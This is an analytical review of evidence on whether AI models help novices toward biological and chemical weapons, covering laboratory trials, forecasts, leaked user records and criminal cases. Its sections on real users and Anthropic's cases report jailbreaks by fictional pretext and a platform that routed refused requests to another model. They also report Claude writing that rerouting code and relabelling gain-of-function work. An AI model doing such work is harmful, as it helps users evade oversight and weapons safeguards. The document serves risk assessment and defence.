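Small trials are especially likely to miss rare successes, and here a single success could be a catastrophe. A trial of ten biologists would have no successes about 11% of the time if one biologist in five could produce a workable plan with a model, and about 90% of the time if one in a hundred could. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments.

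Participants also know whether they have a model, and there is no convincing placebo. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the results. People without a model may give up sooner because they expect to do badly, which would exaggerate the measured uplift. Most of those who answered the written questions were staff on an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. They had little reason to cheat, but also less reason to persist than someone determined to build a weapon would have.

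Some of the novices had relevant experience. A few had tested language models before, and one control participant mentioned past laboratory work in their notes.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that the tests then available were not strong evidence that models enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, mainly because the tests could show so little. Epoch AI still thought that Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards, and that trials of physical work would probably be needed to settle the question. The largest such trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), found no improvement in its main outcome, so higher scores on written tasks may not carry over to the laboratory.

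## Trials in the laboratory

A person can write a good plan and still fail to carry it out. In a laboratory trial, novices work with real equipment and materials, and researchers check what they produce. The materials are harmless, so the results show how well people learn general skills, not whether they could make a weapon.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest of these trials, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four fifths were undergraduates and half had a background in biological sciences, which means many knew more biology than most of the public.

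Participants could work in the laboratory for up to 156 hours, spread over 39 sessions in eight weeks. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models beforehand. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

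The five tasks were micropipetting (measuring very small volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The team called cell culture, cloning and virus production the core tasks because together they stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked but could not ask anyone for help.

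Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task:

| Task | Internet and models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main measure was success at all three core tasks, which four people with models achieved, compared with five who had only the internet. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So few people succeeded that one or two different outcomes could have changed which group did better. The result makes a very large benefit unlikely, but the models could still have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters.

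Success was concentrated in a few people. In the internet group, about nine participants succeeded at virus production and 14 at cloning. Five managed both, whereas fewer than two would have done so if success at the two tasks were unrelated. The average result is a poor guide to how much models help people like these, and an attack might need only one of them. The team looked for types of participant who gained more from the models, such as those with better reasoning skills or more experience of biology, and found none, but it had enough successes to check this only for cell culture.

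Cell culture was also where the models helped most clearly. The difference in the table, 68.8% against 55.3%, just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025). This second comparison is less reliable than it looks, because leaving out people who stopped attending partly undoes the random assignment. The team also tested four tasks separately, so even if the models had no effect, there was about a 10% chance that at least one test would give a P value of 0.025 or lower, assuming the tests were independent. But the model group also succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts, which fits a real benefit.

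The team pooled the data from all five tasks in an analysis it had not planned in advance. It estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could do such a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28% could do it with a model, with a plausible range of 15% to 52%. The team estimated an 85.5% chance that models help at all.

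The team also divided every task except micropipetting into smaller steps. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the model group completed the step; the exception was the last step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward. Even so, people with models started more of the tasks and got further in them. The team estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people progress. With more time, some of these people might have finished, unless models don't help with the last steps.

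### What the missing classifiers mean

The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, so participants did not have to bypass them with jailbreaks, which can make a model's answers worse. The trial therefore shows roughly how much novices gained from mid-2025 models when safeguards did not stop them. Novices who had to jailbreak the same models would probably have gained less, or at best the same.

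The size of that difference would depend on the jailbreak. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by late 2025, and the answers they produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. An expert needed over seven hours to find one for biological misuse on the better defended of two systems, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer. Someone who got a jailbreak of that quality from another person would be in much the same position as Active Site's participants.

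The comparison is not exact because Active Site's tasks were harmless, so they were unlikely to trigger refusals or the subtly wrong answers that some models give to dangerous requests. The small benefit also doesn't mean that classifiers are unnecessary. If the models of mid-2025 gave novices little practical help, the classifiers had little to block, but a better model would give more help that needs blocking.

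### Why novices gained less than benchmarks suggested

Before the trial, o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and it employs one of the trial's senior authors. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, access to models multiplied novices' odds of a right answer on written tasks by 4.16. Many experts therefore expected a large effect in the laboratory too.

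Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 77 people taken before the trial's results were known. The median forecast was that 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 40% and 30%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with medians of 16% and 8%.

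Some of the shortfall came from wrong advice. The models could give participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning they often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with access to models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct ones at a similar rate.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' transcripts, found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. This suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding the novices back. The analysis also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice, so part of the obstacle may have shrunk since the trial.

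A novice would struggle to notice such mistakes. Benchmarks also don't test whether a novice can ask the right question, because experts write the questions in the correct technical terms.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and people with access to models still used it often. A video can show how to keep a sample sterile or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text.

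The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have either. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, even though the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. Using the models more might not have helped, because neither heavier use nor more images predicted success at cell culture. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

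The trial therefore measured the models and their users together. METR notes that this could underestimate how useful the models are in the real world, because many people are slow to learn to use them and outside developers can take months to build good tools around a new model.

In other ways the trial was easier than a real project. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous process. The harmless virus it used is generally considered simpler to make than some viruses that cause disease. Unlike Active Site's participants, however, a determined person could work for far longer than 156 hours, study at home and ask other people for advice.

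### Smaller studies and newer models

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States found slightly better results for the models, but it had only ten participants. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited employees with no laboratory experience for a three-day task of making harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Half had OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet, and everyone could try twice.

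| Outcome | Internet and o1 (5 people) | Internet alone (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 | 3 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 3 | 2 |

Even if the model made no difference, a first-attempt result at least this favourable to it would occur about a quarter of the time. Staff also gave brief guidance to people who got stuck, so the results after two attempts do not show what participants could do unaided. Most of the internet group eventually finished, so a model could not have raised the success rate much.

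While designing the study, the team watched volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It frequently told them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. This might hinder an attacker, but it would also deny that help to honest beginners.

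Los Alamos National Laboratory has said the findings show ways AI can raise novices' skills for both beneficial and malicious purposes. The paper says only that the results are consistent with such an effect.

The UK AI Security Institute has done laboratory studies but has not published figures from them. It reports that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The first finding does not establish uplift, because the institute doesn't say how a control group did, and some of Active Site's participants succeeded with the internet alone. The second finding, which differs from Active Site's result for cell culture, could mean that asking more questions helps, or that people whose experiments were going well had more reason to keep asking.

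The institute did publish a result for a written task. Non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is close to the Scale AI and SecureBio study's result, and much larger than any effect Active Site measured in the laboratory.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of uplift with 2026 models, or one with trained scientists as participants. The lack of trained participants is a serious gap. A model might help biologists with PhDs more than novices, because the biologists already have many of the necessary practical skills and are better able to spot the model's mistakes. It might instead help them less, because they need less help.

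Such trials are slow to organise. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and recommends a new round of trials about every six months.

More recent laboratory evidence concerns what models can do rather than how much they help people. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 devised changes that made a molecular cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and its system card describes a laboratory exercise that took place only in simulation. Turner (2026) explains in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that the exercise measured how much of the work the model could do on its own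 with three harmless organisms. These results suggest that newer models could give better advice, but a novice would still have to ask for it and carry it out.

Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what a repeat of Active Site's trial would find. After seeing the 2025 results, they expected 7% of the model group to complete the core tasks with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. They also lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimate covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Their median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without. The forecasters had overestimated the models' effect in 2025 and may have overcorrected. Progress on benchmarks has also often outpaced forecasts.

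### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Whether better models would change the result depends on what stopped the novices. Some argue that the main barrier is hands-on skill and that a text-based model cannot supply it. Romero-Severson and colleagues agree that skill, not knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person, but they leave open whether a model can improve practical skill. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post about their pilot, criticizes most discussion of AI in biology for treating uplift as a benchmark score.

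The argument is that written protocols tend to leave out such skill, because experts use it without thinking or cannot put it into words. A model trained mainly on text would therefore lack it, and a novice could not learn it from the model's answers.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. This offers some support for the view that a novice with a chatbot would fail for lack of practical skill. But the case doesn't show that practical skill was the deciding factor, because a group can also fail by choosing the wrong material or managing the work badly, and advice from a model might prevent some of those mistakes.

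Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge. Their main premise is that what a person needs to succeed in a technical project can be described in words, and that language models can provide those descriptions. As historical evidence, they cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive, and past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. They also questioned three models from 2024 about producing a known virus and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

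The evidence is weakest on the step from accurate guidance to a finished product, because novices did not try out the models' advice in a laboratory. Active Site's participants had newer models and a fully equipped laboratory, but only about one in 20 completed the core tasks. The Norwegian case also involves chemistry, where the materials do not have to be kept alive, and a single success does not show how many people tried something similar and gave up.

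Still, the case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work. Active Site's participants were mostly students who worked four hours a day and had much less reason to persist. Even a success rate of one in 20 would be worrying if many people tried.

SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole procedure reliably and recognise common failures in weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions, or to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented, can take years, they think.

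Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They add that training materials are easy to find and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. Many people have basic laboratory skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. Teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

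Most students, though, learn these skills from a teacher, in a laboratory, with a tested procedure. Without a teacher or a procedure, fewer than one in five of Active Site's novices succeeded at cloning or at virus production in eight weeks. The virologists' median forecast for the internet group was more than four times the true success rate, which suggests experienced scientists can forget how hard the basics are. SecureBio's estimates could have the same problem. Its claim about the simplest path is also hard to check, because publishing the details could help an attacker.

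Active Site's results also give the SecureBio scientists some support. Cell culture relies on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor, so the team had expected novices to find it hard. More than half of the internet group succeeded at it without a mentor or a model. Far more people failed at cloning, and one of its main difficulties was working out which materials to use, which is a matter of knowledge.

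If basic skills are as easy to acquire as the SecureBio scientists believe, people can learn them by practising and watching videos, and a model may add little. Knowing what to do and how to fix failures would then be a larger part of the remaining barrier, and safeguards can stop a model from providing that knowledge. A repeat of the trial with 2026 models could help to show whether wrong advice or a lack of practical skill was the main obstacle in cloning. If it was wrong advice, the model group's success rate should rise well above 16%, whereas if it was a lack of skill, the rate should stay close to the internet group's.

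## Records of real users and experts' reading of transcripts

Participants in uplift trials know they are in an experiment and are not trying to build a weapon, whereas records of ordinary use include people who might be. These records can show what people asked, how the model answered and how people reacted to a refusal, but they seldom show who those people were or what happened next. The records also have no control group.

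### ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and weapons

In July 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since OpenAI upgraded it in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. The newspaper's sources included current and former employees of the leading AI companies, according to *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026).

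Some of the answers alarmed the people who read them. OpenAI employees thought a person with high-school biology could follow them, and experts in biology and terrorism who later reviewed the conversations judged some "deadly accurate". The South Korean journalist 이 (2026) reported in *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다* that not everyone who asked got answers like these, and that the number who did is not public. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) instead gives the impression that every user received detailed, workable instructions.

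The reviewers' opinion is stronger evidence than an attack success rate because specialists checked whether the answers were right. But they assessed only the text, and a student might understand every step of a procedure and still fail to carry it out, as most of Active Site's novices did with the harder laboratory tasks. The published accounts also don't compare the answers with what the same users could have found through a search engine.

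At least some of the users jailbroke the model. According to one account, they got past the filters with a fictional pretext, and OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards against such requests. OpenAI's internal testing had also found that users might evade the filters over a long conversation, which fits the results of Cisco's tests. However, none of the accounts links the jailbreaks to the answers that the experts found accurate, so some of the worst answers may have been given to users who asked directly.

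None of the accounts describes anyone acting on an answer. This is only weakly reassuring, because OpenAI banned the users without telling the authorities, so the police had no reason to investigate them. American law did not require OpenAI to report the users, and the company told the *Journal* that it alerts law enforcement when it considers a danger credible and real. One user reportedly remarked that a toxic substance could be used to harm family members, which could have been a threat, a joke or part of an invented story. It is also unclear whether the users were planning crimes or testing the chatbot.

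If 300 people had asked such questions and one in a hundred was serious, reporting them all would have required the police to look into 297 harmless people to find the other three. But banning users without reporting them would leave those three free to open another account or use another chatbot. CybersecAsia describes a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 that would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents. The bill's effect on cases like these would depend heavily on whether a suspicious conversation counted as an incident.

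OpenAI told the *Journal* that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. Its bans support the last claim for the accounts it found, but some users had already received answers before they were banned. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that executives had reportedly told staff the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers, and that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's internal risk rating that autumn.

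These records are the most likely to include novices, since anyone can use ChatGPT. But the accounts don't include the users' education or jobs, so the count of hundreds would not distinguish a chemist from a teenager.

### The transcripts shown to the *New York Times*

In April 2026, the *New York Times* described more than a dozen conversations that scientists had held with chatbots to find out what they would reveal about biological weapons. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* reprints the article. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told the *Times* that an unreleased model had shaken him during a paid test, but other examples came from chatbots that anyone could use.

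Several of the transcripts came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI and is known for warning about biological risks. Dance's original article, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, reports that Google's Gemini ranked threats to livestock by the damage they could do, and that Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin meant to sterilise rodents. Esvelt thought a biologist could adapt the toxin to people fairly easily, though the article does not report that anyone made or tested it.

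Another scientist, speaking anonymously, asked Google's Deep Research tool for a protocol to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and received 8,000 words of instructions. The scientist found errors in them but believed they could still have significantly helped someone who meant harm.

The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposals for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists develop and refine a plan. He thought experienced people often have more trouble turning a virus into a weapon than making it. The article quotes individual opinions and gives no common rating, so it is hard to tell how far the seven agreed.

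The Star also quotes Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, who doubted that an amateur could make a virus and compared the task to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. Like Kuhn, Palacios was more concerned about experienced people who use AI.

The newspaper's own reporters were closer to non-experts. When they tried a standard jailbreak, ChatGPT discussed details of a lethal virus. The article does not report a specialist's opinion of that answer. Like the outside tests, it therefore shows that people without scientific training can get past the refusals, but not that they get anything useful.

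In 2023, Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a dangerous pathogen, and it gave accurate instructions, including which materials to buy. He put the unassembled pieces in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a meeting at the White House. The demonstration suggests that the materials were easier to get than officials might have hoped. But Esvelt used his expertise to choose the questions and recognise that the answers were right, and he did not attempt the assembly.

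### Why the companies disagreed

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that its biologists had found the information in Esvelt's Gemini conversations to be public and harmless. It also said its newest models would refuse the more serious requests, including the one for the virus protocol. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said that plausible-sounding text was very different from what a person would need to act.

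Both sides could be right about one of Esvelt's conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT first declined to model how biological material would spread through the air, because the information would be too easy to misuse. It then modelled the spread of pollen over a large city. An OpenAI spokesperson said this did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". That is probably true for a novice, who would lack nearly everything else an attack requires. But the same calculation might be useful to a skilled team that already had the rest, and Kuhn had people with such skills in mind.

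GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, summarises the companies' position as a claim about what an *untrained* person can do. If the companies meant that, they and the experts hardly disagree.

They also disagree about how much it matters that information is public. Each fact in an answer may be public while the combination is not, and a search engine is not much use to someone who doesn't know what to look for. The Scale AI and SecureBio results may suggest that much of what a model contributes is finding the right source. If so, "it was already online" is a weaker defence than it sounds, though it is a better defence against the claim that the model gave a specialist something new.

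An expert who reads a flawed protocol can fill in missing steps and correct mistakes almost without noticing, and so may see a nearly complete plan, while a company's reviewer looking for gaps may see one that would fail. The scientist who received the 8,000 words acknowledged the errors but still considered the answer dangerous, which makes sense if the scientist had in mind a user who could correct them.

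The two sides also tolerate different amounts of risk. Most experts the *New York Times* consulted considered a major biological catastrophe unlikely, but an attack could kill millions of people, so even a small increase in its probability might be unacceptable, even if no single answer was enough to act on. The companies have a commercial interest in the less alarming reading of the transcripts. The newspaper was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time and disclosed this conflict of interest.

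Outsiders cannot settle the dispute by reading the conversations, because the newspaper withheld the dangerous details. Even with the full text, they could not tell how much the conversations would help a novice, which only an uplift trial could measure.

### Five cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, describes five biological cases based on how people had actually used Claude. Anthropic believes no other private company had published evidence of this kind. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It did not name their institutions or countries. In all five cases, the users either were in places where Anthropic does not offer its service or reached it through disguised connections.

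| Case | Who used Claude | What the safeguards did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virologists, through an unauthorised platform | Blocked the original requests, which the platform could then send to a competitor's model | Later, editing of research documents and much of the platform's rerouting code |
| 2 | One researcher, over several weeks | Confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models | Mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design |
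| 3 | One customer of a reseller | Did not block the work, whose stated aim was to weaken a virus | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| 4 | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Left the work largely unblocked, by design | Software for designing molecules that could become medicines or poisons |
| 5 | A researcher in a national programme | Left the work largely unblocked, by design | Toxin design, and progress reports that kept the subject vague |

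The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have given a virus more dangerous properties. The applicants appeared to be civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Similar research can lead to better vaccines, so neither the research nor the institute proves a weapons programme. Anthropic investigated because the application combined this kind of research with a military institute.

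In the second case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a virus that could cause a pandemic if it adapted to people. The plans were at an early stage, and the research group probably had access to samples of the virus. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 because the classifiers on more capable models blocked the subject. Anthropic estimates that these two models provided limited uplift, substantially less than its more capable models would have.

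That is the clearest sign in any of these records that classifiers reduced the help a real user received. But the estimate is Anthropic's own and isn't based on a comparison. "Weak" is also relative, since people with Sonnet 4 outscored the control group in the company's earlier planning trial. An experienced virologist may gain less from such a model than those participants did, or may make better use of it.

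The third case involved a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5. One customer of the reseller used it to write an entire application to a laboratory's funder, including the main hypothesis, the experimental design and plans in case experiments failed. The project was about how a virus evades the immune system. That knowledge can help a scientist weaken a virus or preserve its ability to cause disease. The classifiers allowed the work because the application focused on weakening the virus.

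Anthropic designed its classifiers to keep novices from obtaining information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It did not design them to stop the last two projects, in which researchers were designing new molecules, largely for medical purposes. A classifier can't reliably determine the intent behind work this technical. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted access.

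Vetting would not always reveal the purpose either. Anthropic points out that the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic science or defence work. A scientist in such a programme could answer every question about intent honestly without revealing the programme's purpose.

### Experts and novices in the records

The people in Anthropic's five cases had training, and at least some had laboratories. They asked Claude to do tasks that researchers often give an assistant, such as drafting applications and analysing data. A novice would need help with much more basic problems. Even if Claude sped up the scientists' work considerably, that would be little evidence of whether it could make up for a lack of training.

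How Anthropic searched also affected whom it found. One sweep of 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. A search that starts from research institutions will mainly find scientists. Anthropic also chose its published cases because they were notable and new, so they do not show how common such use is among all its customers. For both reasons, the absence of novices from the five cases is not evidence that novices are not trying.

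Novices may be easier to catch than experts. Anthropic regards openly stated harmful intent as a sign that a person is not very sophisticated, because experienced people can present the same work as medicine or defence. A novice's first questions might therefore trigger a refusal or a ban, while an expert carries on for weeks. But novices are easier to catch only when their intent is visible in the conversation, and in the ChatGPT records, some people who asked very direct questions appear to have received answers before any refusal or ban.

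Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that scientists linked to states of concern routinely evade its access controls, not as evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat. None of the cases involved the Fable or Mythos models.

### Switching between models

A user whose request is refused can continue the project with another model. In Anthropic's first case, a platform that served dozens of life scientists made this switch automatically. Its developers knew that blocked requests annoyed their customers, so they built a mechanism that sent sensitive questions to a competitor's model. A later version included a test that failed if a question Claude would normally refuse reached Claude at all. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developers had described to it as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

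Anthropic closed the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network and warned other AI companies and governments. But the operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from new subscriptions. Meanwhile the virus research continued, and Claude helped edit documents that described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain of function.

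Sometimes the developer suggests the switch. When reporters from the *New York Times* asked Claude about a threat to crops, it refused and offered to continue with an older version. According to *The Star*, Sanderford said this was intentional, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. The older model still described in detail the conditions under which the disease would do the most damage. Such a fallback is safe only if the weaker model lacks the relevant knowledge.

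Even without a deliberate fallback, having several chatbots to choose from makes refusals less effective. If four chatbots each refused a particular request 90% of the time, and their refusals were independent, the chance that at least one would answer would be 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. Refusals are not independent, since every model is more likely to refuse a blatant request. But a single permissive model would raise the chance well above 34%.

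The Decoder mentions a study that found terrorist groups using every major chatbot and jailbreaking them when necessary. The finding covers all of these groups' uses of chatbots, so it is evidence that they are willing to switch chatbots and jailbreak them, not that they are making progress towards biological weapons. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute thinks a terrorist organisation with trained staff could use AI to work out why an experiment had failed and improve the next attempt. Cheap open-weight models with their safeguards removed would let it do so without any developer knowing.

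Switching models also splits up the evidence, because each company sees only the part of a project that its own model handled. A series of questions that would look alarming together may look ordinary when divided between three companies. The safeguards are still of some use if they push the user towards a worse model, as they did in Anthropic's second case.

### Use that leaves no usable record

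Companies can count only the attempts they detect. At OpenAI, 300 detected users would mean 600 in total if monitoring caught half of them, or 3,000 if it caught one in ten. When the share caught is unknown, a rise in bans could mean more dangerous use or better detection.

Some use leaves no transcripts to examine. Customers of the platform in Anthropic's first case continued to reach Claude through partners that had zero data retention, an arrangement under which the content of conversations is not stored. A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with any developer. People can also make existing records harder to interpret. In Anthropic's cases about conventional weapons, the users split their projects over many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose.

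One of those cases left a more informative record. A group in Yemen used Claude to help write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired one, and returned within hours to find out why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic could therefore see part of the cycle of planning, testing and repair, which is important for refining an approach. It saw nothing comparable in the biological cases, where the conversations mostly concerned plans and documents. It learned of the rocket test only because the users came back to discuss it.

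Records of real use cannot show what a person would have done without the model. In an example Pearl gives from outside biology, members of the jihadist group Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, then used the motorcycles in an attack. A good book on motocross would probably have helped them as much, but a transcript would look equally damning whether or not the chatbot made a difference.

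### Criminal cases

Police and courts can find out things that an AI company cannot, such as whether a person bought materials. Police in Gujarat, India, arrested a 35-year-old doctor in the second half of 2025 and accused him of trying to extract a biological toxin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State. A lead investigator told the *New York Times* that the doctor had sought advice on his preparations from ChatGPT and from Google searches that used AI.

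In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency charged the doctor and two other men with conspiring to poison people in public places. The agency alleges that he had turned his home into a secret laboratory (Rediff, *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor among 3 in ISIS bioterror conspiracy case*, 2026). It also alleges that the three worked under handlers abroad (News On AIR, *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot*, 2026). If so, they could have got advice from those handlers as well as from a chatbot.

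A special court refused the doctor bail in August. The Gujarati journalist Chavda (2026), in *અમદાવાદ*, reported the court's reasoning that a professional doctor could not have been unaware of how dangerous the toxin was. That reasoning makes the case a poor example of AI turning a novice into a threat, although refusing bail is not a conviction. OpenAI said that, judging by public reports, the doctor had asked for information that was already online. Google said it did not know enough to comment. The public record does not establish that he jailbroke a model or that its answers advanced his preparations.

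One US case involves an apparent non-expert, but only one intended victim and no weapon in the usual sense. A man in Charlotte, North Carolina, fell severely ill in July 2025 after having drinks at home, and recovered. He later found a note in his wife's handwriting that listed drugs, marked some as lethal and included a reminder to delete ChatGPT conversations. Police found evidence that she had used ChatGPT to research lethal combinations, according to PowerTalk 1460's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026).

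Prosecutors dropped the charges against her in April 2026 because they could not prove an overt act. Nobody had preserved the physical evidence, and there was not enough medical documentation. The man sued OpenAI in November, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the plan and supplied practical details over several months. These are one side's claims in a civil case. PowerTalk 1460 reports that they concern a user who had come to treat the chatbot as a confidant. If that account is right, ChatGPT would have failed to refuse ordinary requests rather than failed to resist a jailbreak.

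Chatbots also appear in investigations of other kinds of attack. According to The Pioneer's *NIA chargesheets 10 in Red Fort car bomb blast case* (2026), one of the men accused over the car bomb that killed 11 people near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025 allegedly used ChatGPT and YouTube to research rockets and explosives. As more people use chatbots to look things up, chatbots will appear in more criminal cases whether or not they make crimes easier.

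The small number of known cases does not rule out a real effect, because biological attacks were already rare. There have been a few dozen since 1970, most of them fairly small. If the total were 40, that would be about 0.7 a year, and a 50% increase would add roughly one attack every three years. Distinguishing such an increase from chance could take a decade or more of crime records.

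## The thinner evidence on chemical weapons

Most public trials of uplift concern biology, although chemical plots have been far more common than biological ones. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists ten earlier studies with human participants. Eight covered only biology, one covered mainly biology, and one mixed all four CBRN fields. The paper also cites a database of plots by individuals and groups outside governments, with 387 chemical plots and 89 biological ones. Similarly, most of the worrying questions that real users asked ChatGPT were about poisons.

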